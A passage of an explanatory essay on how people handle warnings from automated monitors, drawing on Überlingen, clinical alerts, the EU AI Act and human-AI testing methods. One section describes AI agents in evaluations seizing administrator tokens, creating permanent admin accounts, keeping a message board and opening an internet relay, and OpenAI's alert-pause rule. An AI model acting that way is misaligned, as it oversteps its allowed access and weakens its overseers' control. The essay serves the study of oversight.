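| **Advice only** | The batch carries on | The batch carries on | Ines, who loses time and attention |
| **Override with a stated reason** | The batch carries on once she has entered a reason | The batch carries on and the warning stays open | Ines, who also has to write the reason |
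| **A second person must agree** | The batch carries on only if the shift manager agrees | The plant has to choose a default | Ines and the manager, and the plant if the batch waits for them |
| **Stop unless the warning is shown false** | The feed slows unless she can show that cooling is normal | The feed slows | The plant, which loses production |
| **Automatic action** | The feed slows before she can object | The feed slows | The plant, and anyone whom the stop itself harms |

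Under all five rules, the people near the reactor bear the risk when someone dismisses a correct warning. The last two rules make it hardest for Ines to dismiss one, but they also turn the monitor's false alarms into lost production. At the 5 per cent setting, the cooling monitor gives 2,495 false alarms in 50,000 batches. Automatic action would slow all 2,495 of the batches with false alarms. If Ines could clear nine in ten of the false alarms in time with a working flow meter, the fourth rule would slow about 250. Whether the lost production is worth it depends on how bad a needless stop is compared with a miss, as in the stopping rule.

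Asking for a reason takes little effort, but the reason should be something a reviewer can check, such as "flow 52 at 3.14" instead of "river warm".

The second-person rule comes in two versions with opposite effects. One requires both people to agree before dismissing a warning, and the other requires both to agree before acting on it. Among the plant's 200 conflicting warnings, a single supervisor acted on 40 per cent of the correct ones and 25 per cent of the wrong ones. If a second person judged independently and just as well, the two versions would give the following results.

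| Who decides | Correct warnings acted on, out of 120 | Wrong warnings acted on, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| One supervisor | 48 | 20 |
| Two, and either can act | 77 | 35 |
| Two, and both must agree to act | 19 | 5 |

Both versions reduce one kind of error by increasing the other, much as changing the threshold does, without making anyone better at telling correct warnings from wrong ones. The effect would be smaller in practice, because a manager who hears "it's only the river again" before looking at the screen is not judging independently.

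### Two instructions at Überlingen

If a plant never chooses a rule, its staff have to invent one during the emergency. Two airline crews were in that position on the night of 1 July 2002, when a Boeing 757 carrying cargo and a Tupolev 154 with 60 passengers collided near Überlingen, on Lake Constance. All 71 people on board died. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the collision from both cockpits' recorders.

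Both aircraft had TCAS, a system that detects other aircraft by their transponders. It first announces "traffic, traffic". If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or level off. The units on the two aircraft coordinate, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

The aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths, controlled from Zurich. One controller was working there while his colleague rested, an arrangement the air navigation company's management had tolerated for years. The table lists the events leading up to the collision.

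| Seconds left | Tupolev, flying west | Boeing, flying north |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | "Traffic, traffic" | "Traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic. | |
| 36 | The pilot starts down. At the same moment TCAS announces "climb, climb". | TCAS announces "descend, descend", and the captain starts down two seconds later. |
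| 33 | The copilot reports that TCAS is calling for a climb. The instructor answers, "He is guiding us down". | |
| 30 | The pilot pulls back, and the descent stops getting steeper. | |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the instructor acknowledges it. | |
| 27 | The pilot pushes the nose down again. | The copilot sees the other aircraft. |
| 22 | | "Increase descent, increase descent" |
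| 13 | | The crew reports "TCAS descent" to the controller. |
| 8 | "Increase climb". The copilot again points out that TCAS is calling for a climb. | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev crew noticed the warning and understood it. They had been discussing the other aircraft for well over a minute and had seen on their display that it was at their own height. But they had no agreed way to choose between the TCAS instruction and the controller's, and the instructor, who was in command, chose the controller's. A spare copilot, who sat behind the commander and had no official function on the flight, twice repeated the TCAS instruction. The navigator said that the other aircraft was going to pass beneath them, which was a good reason not to descend, but nobody acted on his remark.

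The Tupolev crew's decision to follow the controller was understandable, since keeping aircraft apart is a controller's job. But he did not know that TCAS had told the Tupolev to climb. Its crew never told him, and when the Boeing's crew reported their descent, he was busy with a third aircraft approaching Friedrichshafen. He had also told the Tupolev crew that the traffic was at two o'clock, to their right, when it was coming from the left.

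Another warning never reached Zurich. A controller in Karlsruhe had an alert about the same two aircraft and tried to phone his colleague, but maintenance had disabled Zurich's main telephone system.

Either TCAS or the controller could have kept the aircraft apart. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, one would have climbed while the other descended. If the Boeing's crew had ignored TCAS and stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev, on the path it actually flew, would have passed about 1,100 feet below. The aircraft collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. So when several people act on coordinated warnings, they all need to have the same rule and know that the others have it too.

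In 2002, such a rule did not exist everywhere. BFU found the regulations incomplete and partly contradictory, and counted this among the systemic causes. Albright writes in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* that US regulations clearly required pilots to follow TCAS in a disagreement, while those of ICAO, the United Nations agency for aviation, did not cover such disagreements. There had already been a near miss in Japan in January 2001, when a trainee controller gave one of two airliners an instruction that conflicted with TCAS. The aircraft, carrying 677 people in total, only just avoided each other.

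### What pilots have done since

In the passages that FlightGlobal quotes, BFU concluded that the only safe procedure was for crews to follow a resolution advisory even if it contradicted a controller's instruction. Checking with the controller first could use up the time needed for the manoeuvre. ICAO's rules now require crews to follow the advisory. According to OPSGROUP, an association of flight operators, a crew may disregard one only if following it would expose the aircraft to something more dangerous, such as terrain or a stall. A crew following an advisory must tell the controller, who then stops giving that aircraft instructions that would change its path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

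A false advisory under this rule causes a short, unplanned climb or descent and some disruption to the controller's plan, which is minor compared with a collision. But people may still not follow the rule, even though it is clear.

The best data come from Michalski and Drozdowski's *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (2022), a study for EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic. They used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours, and found 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. Of those they could assess, pilots had followed 38 per cent correctly after eight seconds. In 34 per cent of cases, the aircraft was moving in the opposite direction to the advisory.

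These figures, which the press and pilots' associations repeated, make pilots look worse than they were. The standard model gives a pilot five seconds to react. An aircraft in level flight then needs about three more to reach the required rate of descent, so even a correct response would fall slightly short at eight seconds. Compliance was better after 12 seconds, but it differed greatly between types of advisory.

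| Response after 12 seconds | Climb or descend (179 advisories) | Level off (695 advisories) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correctly | 26% | 63% |
| Too weak | 58% | 6% |
| Opposite direction | 11% | 19% |
| Excessive | 6% | 12% |

For level-off advisories, 42 per cent of responses were in the opposite direction at eight seconds. That share more than halved over the next four seconds, so many of those pilots were probably late rather than disobedient. For climb and descend advisories, time made little difference, and the most common fault was responding in the right direction but too weakly. The required rate is usually 1,500 feet a minute, so a pilot who climbs at 1,000 has accepted the warning but still fails this test.

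Differences in definition may also explain why pilots' own accounts are more favourable. In a survey of 3,800 pilots by EUROCONTROL and IATA, the airlines' association, pilots reported not following 15 per cent of advisories (*TCAS RA not followed*). SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey* gives earlier estimates ranging from 1 to 35 per cent. Even a single experiment can produce very different figures, depending on how compliance is measured. In Pritchett and Fleming's *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (2013), pilots complied for 96.6 per cent of an advisory's duration on average, but complied fully in only 68 per cent of runs.

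The main reason pilots gave in the survey, in 45 per cent of cases, was that they could see the other aircraft. US rules allow a crew not to respond if they have definitely seen the aircraft that caused the advisory and can keep safely clear of it, so under those rules this counts as an override for a checked reason. But at night, or with several aircraft nearby, a pilot may be looking at the wrong one. The radar data also suggest that seeing the other aircraft doesn't explain every case. Michalski and Drozdowski found plenty of incorrect responses at high altitude, even though people in aviation generally believe that pilots disregard advisories mostly at low altitude, where other traffic is easier to see. Their study did not examine the reasons.

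The radar study didn't separate out advisories that contradicted a controller, so it can't show how often crews now make the choice the Tupolev crew made. Without comparable figures from before 2002, nobody can say how much the rule raised compliance. Following an advisory did increase the vertical distance between aircraft. But according to FlightGlobal, EUROCONTROL cautioned that there were too few cases of a wrong response greatly reducing that distance to draw statistically significant conclusions.

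Pilots sometimes fail to comply because the warning is unclear. Learmount describes an Airbus A319 pilot who received the advisory "adjust vertical speed" while climbing. It meant that he should climb more slowly, but he climbed much faster and nearly hit another aircraft. Manufacturers later replaced those words with "level off". Clear wording is more important when pilots must obey immediately, because they have no time to work out an ambiguous message.

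Airbus lets the autopilot fly the advisory on its A380 and A350, partly because it feared that pilots would react too slowly or wrongly, according to 50SkyShades' *Risks from in flight pilot error persist*. This ought to help most with late and weak responses. Pritchett and Fleming found that automatic execution made full compliance more common, but greatly reduced compliance with "crossing climbs", in which the aircraft has to climb through the other's altitude. Their published summary doesn't explain why. Pilots may have intervened because the manoeuvre seemed to take them towards the danger. If so, automation failed with the warnings that most contradicted what the pilots believed.

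### Pausing when nobody can clear the alert

A flight crew that hears "climb" has seconds to respond, but people who supervise AI agents often have longer. A rule can therefore give them time to investigate, as long as it also specifies what happens when that time runs out. OpenAI set out such a rule in August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach.

OpenAI's monitors read agents' written reasoning and actions. The most severe alerts, such as those about an agent crossing a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams can't "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company was also working on software that would end an evaluation if the paged staff didn't respond within a short period.

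A false alarm under this rule stops the researchers' evaluation, but they can usually run it again. The rule also requires staff to have a reason for letting an evaluation continue, which the responders who did so in June did not need.

The rule might not have stopped the June evaluation. OpenAI describes it in connection with the monitors of agents' reasoning, whereas the June alert came from a tool that watches the network. It is also unclear what "false positive" means. The June scan was real, but it came from agents in a hacking test, so a responder who thinks "it's only the evaluation" could call the alert false after five minutes and comply with the rule. The rule would work better if a flag counted as false only after staff had checked that the agents stayed within what their task allowed. The June responders couldn't have cleared the alert on that basis, because they already knew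 about the agents' message board.

Agents can also do a lot in half an hour. At 20:15 on 26 June, agents obtained an administrator's token for the service that hosted the board. By 20:28 they had created one permanent administrator account, and by 20:37 another. A month earlier, agents had set up a relay to the public internet at 20:49 and were running a search through it five minutes later. OpenAI has a separate goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, so an hour could pass before anyone paused anything if both periods were used in full. That would still be much faster than the five and a half hours responders took on 19 July. For alerts about stolen credentials or new administrator accounts, though, it would be safer to pause first and investigate afterwards, just as a pilot acts on a terrain warning before investigating it.

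When alerts arrive in groups, the time limit can lead the team to pause harmless activities. Suppose three alerts arrive together and one team needs 20 minutes to investigate each. The team clears the first after 20 minutes, and the 30-minute limit passes while it is investigating the second. It should then pause the other two activities, even if they are harmless. This is the intended result, but if it happens every day, the researchers who lose their runs will press for quicker clearances, and the team can easily give them by lowering its standard for "conclusively".

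OpenAI's technical report introduced the rule as part of a plan and contains no results from its use. Outsiders could judge the rule from a few figures: how many alerts paged staff, how many of those led to a pause, how long the pause took, and how many of the alerts that staff cleared proved correct when someone else checked a sample. The number of pauses alone would not be enough, because few pauses could mean either that agents behaved well or that staff cleared every alert.

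### When stopping does the harm

All of this assumes that stopping is safe, but in prescribing it sometimes isn't. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested an almost complete block on ordering the blood thinner warfarin together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that can cause dangerous bleeding. They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia either to a control group or to a group whose ordering system included the block.

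The block was very successful by the measure the researchers chose. They counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of the alert. Clinicians gave the desirable response to 111 of 194 alerts (57 per cent) in the group with the block and to 20 of 148 (14 per cent) in the control group.

They nevertheless ended the trial early, because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. Two had to wait for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. Four delays among 194 alerts is about 2 per cent, but the alert was supposed to protect these patients. The main measure could not have revealed the problem, because it counted an order as a success when the clinician gave up on it, even if the patient needed it.

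The trial shows that when a warning is wrong, a block that the doctor can't get past in time leaves the patient without a treatment, whereas an alert that the doctor can dismiss wastes only a few seconds. It does not show that the block did more harm than good overall, since that would require knowing how many bleeds it prevented. A hospital could keep a strong block and reduce this risk by giving urgent cases a quick way through, such as a pharmacist who answers at once and can release the drug. Stopping an AI agent can also cause harm. Pausing a test is usually harmless, but pausing an agent halfway through moving a hospital's patient records could leave staff with neither the old system nor the new one, so the designer has to work out a safe stopping point beforehand.

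### Telling everyone else

A sound decision about a warning can still fail if other people keep acting on the original warning. In October 2025, AI software from Omnilert that looks for weapons in camera video reported that a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, might have a gun. The school district's security staff reviewed the alert, saw that there was no weapon and cancelled it. According to the principal's letter to families, she did not realise the alert had been cancelled and reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct for support. Armed officers handcuffed and searched a 16-year-old who had been holding a bag of crisps.

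A reviewer recognized the software's alert as a false alarm and rejected it, but the cancellation did not change what the principal did, so the student still suffered the consequences. Omnilert said afterwards that the process had worked as intended, which is understandable from the company's position because human review had caught the mistake.

Something similar had happened at Überlingen, where the Boeing's crew reported "TCAS descent" 13 seconds before the collision and got no answer, so they couldn't know whether the controller had taken it in. In both cases, the person who needed the information was sent it correctly but did not use it. Three practices address this.

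The sender treats a message as delivered only when the receiver has repeated its substance, which gives both of them evidence that they share the same understanding. A cancellation needs the same confirmation as an alarm and has to go to everyone who received the alarm. If one of them doesn't confirm, somebody phones that person.

**Each open warning has one named owner**, who is responsible until they close it or hand it to someone who accepts it. OpenAI's plan includes deciding in advance who may pause an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Restart approval is easy to overlook. In July, evaluations resumed before the leaders responsible for incident response understood what the agents' messages meant.

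Anyone about to act on a warning can see its status (open, dismissed or confirmed), who set it, and on what evidence.

At Ines's plant, on a night when the flow meter works, the record might look like this.

| Time | Status | Owner | Evidence | Who has confirmed receipt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.10 | Open | Ines | Valve at 90 per cent and still opening | Ines |
| 3.14 | Confirmed | Ines | Flow at 36, so too little water is getting through | Technician |
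| 3.40 | Confirmed, spare strainer in use | Ines | Valve back at 60 per cent | Technician |
| 6.00 | Confirmed, weed still in the river | Day supervisor | Ines's notes and the clogged strainer | Day supervisor |

Dismissed warnings should stay in the record too, so that a supervisor can see whether several of them might share a cause.

For teams that include AI agents, Lindley and colleagues recommend showing who is responsible for verifying a piece of work, and recording the reasons for a decision where a later reader would otherwise struggle to assess it. They also point out that people can disagree about the status of work, such as whether the evidence has been verified well enough. A bare label such as "verified" can hide that disagreement. For the same reason, a warning's record should show who dismissed it, not just that it was dismissed.

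They advise against showing everything to everyone, because keeping everyone informed takes effort. Instead, they would prompt people to check their understanding at "consequential moments", when someone is about to act on uncertain information and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others. Signs of such a moment include an action that is hard to reverse and a transfer of responsibility, and the principal's report to the police officer had both. A system built on this idea would have shown her the cancellation at that point, but only if she had made the report through the system rather than by phone or in person.

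Lindley and colleagues have not yet tested these proposals. Confirmed receipt has been used much more in practice, since pilots and controllers routinely read instructions back to each other.

Even an accurate display can't always replace a rule. Aircraft now send details of their resolution advisories to ground stations, and a control centre could show them to its controllers. The radar software in Michalski and Drozdowski's study, which used these transmissions, processed new data every four seconds. At Überlingen, the controller repeated his instruction seven seconds after the advisory. With a delay of four seconds, he would have had three seconds to see the message, understand it and change his mind. He had also given his first instruction before the advisory was issued. Controllers may still benefit from seeing advisories, but the crews at Überlingen would have needed to know which instruction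 took priority.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for systems that it classes as high-risk, such as many of those used in hiring, education and medical devices. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
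- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 names only one human error, automation bias, and omits the opposite error of dismissing a correct output. This makes sense for a system that recommends rejecting a job applicant, where the law is mainly meant to stop a person from approving the recommendation without thinking, but it suits warnings less well. A supervisor who silences every alert unread is using her power to disregard the output, and a company could give her every control on the list without finding out how often she is wrong.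 The duty to monitor for anomalies partly covers this, but Article 14 sets no rule for what happens when a supervisor disagrees with a warning.

It comes closest for systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on such an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Police, border and asylum work is exempt where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. This is the version of the second-person rule in which both people must agree before anyone acts. It protects people whom the system has wrongly identified, but it also means that more correct identifications are missed. Requiring separate checks is meant to keep the two judgements independent. A plant that applied the same rule to cooling alarms would fail to act on more real alarms, which is the error it most needs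 to avoid.

These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for most high-risk uses. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices and machinery. The Act generally exempts testing and development before a system reaches the market, so Article 14 would probably not have applied to evaluations like OpenAI's even if it had been in force.

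## Training supervisors and testing them with the system

The AI Act requires overseers to have the necessary competence and training, but a company can't find out whether they do by testing the AI system alone. The cooling monitor at Ines's plant would still catch 90 per cent of blockages if she silenced every warning unread. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) observe in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that testing has concentrated on the technical product and neglected how it works with its operators.

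### Why separate test results are not enough

One shortcut for estimating how many hazards a team will miss is to test the person and the AI separately and multiply their miss rates. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a person who finds 80 per cent of hazards and an AI that finds 60 per cent. If the team misses a hazard only when both miss it, its miss rate is 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 per cent. On that assumption, even a weak AI catches more than half of the hazards the person misses.

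The calculation assumes that the person searches just as well when the AI is silent, and that nobody dismisses a correct warning. The British mammogram readers broke the first assumption, because they found far fewer of the cancers that the AI missed when they read with the AI than when they read alone. Suppose the person in the example misses 55 per cent of the hazards that the AI misses, instead of 20, and dismisses one in ten of its correct warnings. The team then misses

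0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.28

or 28 per cent of hazards, compared with 20 per cent for the person alone.

A joint test should also compare the team with people alone and with the AI alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which an AI's help raised people's accuracy from 55 to 69 per cent, but the AI alone was right in 73 per cent of cases. The review also describes a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others, which found that teams of people and AI did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone, mostly in decision-making tasks.

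Testing the system by itself is still worthwhile, because a monitor that misses most hazards isn't worth a supervisor's time. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) proposes using cheaper stand-ins for a human team while designers are trying out versions, and saving tests with real participants mainly for systems close to deployment.

### Nurses with good and bad predictions

Morey, Rayo and Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, published a large joint test in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. In their study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical cases from intensive care, as if they were monitoring the patients remotely. They always saw the patient's vital signs, lab results and demographic details. There were four versions of the display:

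- no help from the AI
- the AI's prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention
- notes from the AI that highlighted relevant data
- both the prediction and the notes.

Participants then rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. The researchers scored performance as better when participants were more concerned about emergency patients and less concerned about the others.

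In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers report that participants did 53 to 67 per cent better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading.

These figures give the change in participants' concern as a percentage of the gap between their ratings of emergencies and other patients when they had no AI, not as a percentage of patients. Suppose that without AI they rated their concern at 7 for a typical emergency and 4 for a typical other patient, a gap of three points. An improvement of 60 per cent would then move a rating 1.8 points in the right direction. A loss of 100 per cent would move it three points in the wrong direction, so an emergency patient would get a 4, the same as a typical other patient. A loss of 120 per cent would lower the emergency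 patient's rating to 3.4.

The algorithm got some cases wrong that nurses found easy without AI, and nurses using it then mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse. The researchers conclude from further analyses that participants could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones, and that they were neither lazy nor deliberately leaving the decision to the AI.

Adding notes to the prediction made no significant difference. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away" (Ohio State University, *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, 2025). A less prominent bar might have done less harm, but the experiment didn't include one.

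With 462 participants, the averages should be fairly precise for these ten patients. But the most misleading predictions can only have come from a few of them, and the results might differ with other patients. Most participants were undergraduates, and none could check on the patients in person.

The gain of 60 per cent and the loss of 108 per cent are also for the two extremes, very good and very misleading predictions. If every prediction were one or the other, the tool would improve the average rating as long as it misled nurses in fewer than about 36 per cent of cases. A hospital could therefore see an average gain from a tool that leads its nurses to overlook emergencies, which is why the researchers object to judging such tools by an average.

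### Joint Activity Testing

The researchers call their method Joint Activity Testing. Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, describe it as evaluating how people and machines perform together as the challenge to them increases. It works roughly like this:

1. Choose a measure of performance, such as the gap in concern between emergency patients and others.
2. Choose a measure of challenge, such as how misleading the AI's output is.
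3. Collect cases that cover the whole range, including some where the AI does well, some where it is mediocre and some where it fails.
4. Have people like the future users work through the cases with and without the AI.
5. Plot performance against challenge, with a separate curve for each version of the system.
6. Look for the point where a curve drops sharply. The developers call a team brittle if its performance collapses as the challenge grows.

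Here is an invented result for two displays at Ines's plant. The figures are the percentage of cases that supervisors handled correctly.

| What the monitor does | Share of real cases | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a correct, clear message | 90% | 95 | 85 |
| Gives a vague message | 5% | 85 | 80 |
| Points to the wrong conclusion | 5% | 30 | 60 |
| **Average over real cases** | | **91** | **84** |

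Display A has the better average, but supervisors who use it fail in 70 per cent of the cases where the monitor misleads them. If those failures overheat reactors while most others cause short delays, the plant should choose display B. If all failures are equally serious, it should choose A.

Morey and Rayo also want to use the curves to predict how a team will perform in untested situations. These predictions are the least certain part of the method, because a curve that falls gradually over the tested cases can still drop sharply beyond them. The evidence that the method is useful comes mainly from the laboratory that developed it. The researchers write that each of their tests revealed significant vulnerabilities, so they have not yet described a system in which a test found none.

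Such tests are slow and expensive, so it makes sense to remove obvious faults first. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) gives fourteen rules of thumb that reviewers can use to score a design from 1 (clearly violated) to 5 (clearly applied). One rule is to show current data next to past values and expectations. For instance, a marathon runner's resting heart rate can set off a hospital alarm all night, and a nurse who sees the runner's usual rate will know why. For Ines, the display could show how far the valve opened on earlier warm nights. Rayo says that even a technology that scores well on the laboratory's design principles probably isn't ready until it has been tested on people.

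### Training people on the system's mistakes

Letting supervisors experience a system's failure seems to do more than telling them it can fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 24 people run a simulated plant with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, one group saw the aid miss faults, and the other was only told that it might fail. The first group later monitored the plant more carefully for missed alarms and made fewer errors of omission. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more than the other group and made as many errors of commission.

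So the training made people careful about the kind of failure they had seen, rather than simply less trusting of the aid in general. In a similar simulation, operators who had trained with automation that missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis a week later. The training had also affected how much they trusted the system, but those differences disappeared during the three-hour test.

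The results roughly fit the conclusion of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Training reduced one of the two kinds of error in one small experiment, which doesn't show that it can prevent both.

For Ines, this suggests that her training should include false alarms, blockages that the monitor misses and messages that name the wrong cause. It should also include correct warnings on warm nights, when her usual explanation is convincing but wrong. Showing her only the monitor's mistakes could teach her to dismiss correct warnings. This is a particular risk because Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that failures affect people more strongly than good experiences do.

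None of these results shows whether exposure to errors makes people better at telling correct warnings from wrong ones, because they count only responses to the system's mistakes. A trainer who also records responses to correct warnings can calculate a standard measure of discrimination from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of correct warnings accepted) − z(share of wrong warnings accepted)

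Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. The plant's supervisors accepted 40 per cent of the correct warnings that contradicted them and 25 per cent of the wrong ones, so their d′ is 0.42. Suppose that after training they accept 60 per cent of the correct warnings. If they also accept 43 per cent of the wrong ones, d′ is 0.43, and training has only made them more willing to accept warnings. If they still accept 25 per cent of the wrong ones, d′ is 0.93, and they have become much better at telling correct warnings from wrong ones.

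Explaining how the system works may help more than exposing people to its errors. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), people performed substantially better with an automated aid when their instructions explained simple features of its algorithm, but showing its confidence on each trial did not help. A trainer could show Ines why the flow meter is worth reading by explaining that the monitor compares only valve positions and so cannot distinguish a warm river from a blockage.

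The same experiment found only a modest correlation between how much people trusted the automation and how often they followed it. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025), people's trust did not follow changes in the automation's reliability, even though they got immediate feedback on their own performance. A company therefore can't use a trust questionnaire to find out whether training has worked.

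### Drills with planted cases

Airport security has long used planted cases to test and train screeners. Software called threat image projection inserts a picture of a weapon or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. After the screener decides, the software shows a message that the threat was artificial. The airport can then calculate how many threats each screener detects, which would be hard to do with real bombs because there are so few. The images also give screeners practice at finding things they almost never see.

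Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose something similar for people who use AI advice in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*. They define over-reliance as trying to follow AI advice on a problem the person would solve more effectively alone. In a reliance drill, the organisation secretly worsens the AI's output and sees whether the user notices.

Hunter and colleagues describe five steps for a drill: the organisation decides how to impair the AI, assesses the risk, runs the drill, checks for harm, and corrects any over-reliance, starting with a simple warning to the user. In their example, an AI drafts doctors' replies to patients, and one draft in a thousand contains a small but important medical mistake. The email system can stop the doctor from sending that draft. The researchers rule out live drills where a mistake could be catastrophic, such as in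 controlling nuclear weapons, and would use a separate training environment in those cases.

Hunter and colleagues outline a trial with about 150 medical students but report no results. One group would answer questions alone, a second would have AI advice, and a third would have the same advice plus one or two planted mistakes with feedback. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether this training reduces over-reliance and whether it also makes people reject good advice.

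The drill has a serious weakness for anyone who supervises warnings, because a user who rejects everything passes every time. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that people can also rely on AI too little, and suggest that future tests cover both errors. A drill for warnings has to include correct ones that the supervisor is inclined to doubt.

It is hard to insert such a warning while the plant is running. To make a false blockage convincing, the software would have to show Ines false readings for reactor 2, which would hide the reactor's true state. If it only sent a false warning, she might slow a healthy batch, and the false alarm would give her another reason to doubt the next message. The plant should use a simulator or replay data recorded on past nights. Testing is easier with AI agents, because a company can run a misbehaving agent in an isolated copy of its systems and mix that agent's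 alerts with real ones, as long as pausing that agent doesn't pause anything else.

Drills also produce data slowly. A doctor who sends 20 of these emails a day would get one planted mistake every 50 working days, or about five a year. That is too few to judge one doctor, but a hospital with 200 such doctors would collect about a thousand results a year.

### A test plan for one warning channel

To test the cooling warning, the plant could build four kinds of simulator case.

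| Kind of case | What is happening | What the supervisor has seen | Good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning right, picture wrong | Weed is clogging the strainer | A hot evening and a log entry about the warm river | Read the flow meter, change her mind and slow the feed |
| Warning wrong, picture right | The river is warm | The same | Read the flow meter, reject the warning and carry on |
| Both right | Weed is clogging the strainer | A report of weed at the water intake | Slow the feed promptly |
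| No warning, hazard present | Weed is clogging the strainer | A report of weed at the water intake | Read the flow meter without a prompt |

The first two kinds should look identical until the supervisor opens the flow meter. If the screens differ in any other way, she may learn to recognise the test cases and answer correctly without checking.

The designer of a test case can't control what a supervisor concludes from the evidence she is shown. A supervisor who suspects weed despite the hot evening already agrees with the warning, so her case belongs in the third row. The plant should sort the cases by the first judgement each supervisor records, and report how many it moved to a different row.

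For each case, the plant needs to record:

- her first explanation, and how likely she thinks a blockage is
- which displays she opened, and when
- what she did, how long she took and whether she later reversed it
- her explanation after the warning
- what she told the technician, and what the technician understood.

The test should report each kind of case separately and compare the results with two baselines: supervisors who get no warnings, and a rule of obeying every warning. Asking supervisors whether the warnings helped is not enough. In a METR study described in AI Frontiers, software developers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed they had finished 20 per cent faster.

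Before anyone takes the test, the plant should decide what results would lead it to change or reject the channel. It should also run a smaller version of the test after each major change to the monitor.

### How many cases the test needs

Suppose 100 supervisors from several plants each face one case in which the warning is right and their picture is wrong, and 40 of them revise it. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for a share p from n independent cases is

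p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

which here gives

0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100) = 0.40 ± 0.10

so the true rate is plausibly between 30 and 50 per cent. With 25 cases the interval would run from 21 to 59 per cent, which is wide enough to include both a poor channel and a fairly good one. Halving the width takes four times as many cases.

A single plant may have only 20 supervisors. If each of them does five cases, there are again 100 results, but they contain less information, because someone who dismisses one warning is likely to dismiss the next. With a moderate correlation of 0.2 between one person's answers, the number of independent cases is effectively

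100 / (1 + 4 × 0.2) = 56

and the interval widens to between 27 and 53 per cent. Recruiting more supervisors therefore helps more than giving the same ones more cases. The plant also needs several different scenarios, or it will learn only how people respond to one particular night.

Comparing two versions of a message takes even more cases. If the new wording raises the rate from 40 to 55 per cent, the plant needs about 170 independent cases for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

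A small test can still be enough to show that a warning channel works badly, for example if 18 of 20 supervisors dismiss a correct warning. If all 20 respond correctly, that is weaker evidence that the channel works, because the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent.

### Reviewing dismissed warnings every month

A test covers only the situations its designers thought of, so the company also has to check how supervisors respond to real warnings. At Ines's plant, supervisors dismiss 132 warnings a year, or 11 a month, and a reviewer can examine all of them. A company that runs AI agents may have to take a sample. Suppose its staff dismiss 2,000 alerts in a month, and reviewers examine a random sample of 100 and find that four were correct. The best estimate is that staff dismissed 80 correct alerts. The simple formula above works badly for such small counts, but Wilson's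 interval gives a range from about 30 to 200.

The reviewers need to find out quickly whether the warning was correct, for example by having someone open the strainer before anyone cleans it. They should also judge the supervisor's reasoning before they learn the outcome, to avoid hindsight bias. Reasoning and outcome together give four possible results, each of which calls for a different response.

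| | The dismissal was right | The dismissal was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **She had checked her reason** | Leave the decision alone, and see whether the monitor can stop giving this false alarm | Improve the check, because it misled her |
| **She had not checked** | Find out why, since she could as easily have been wrong | Find out why, and change the training or the response rule before the next warning |

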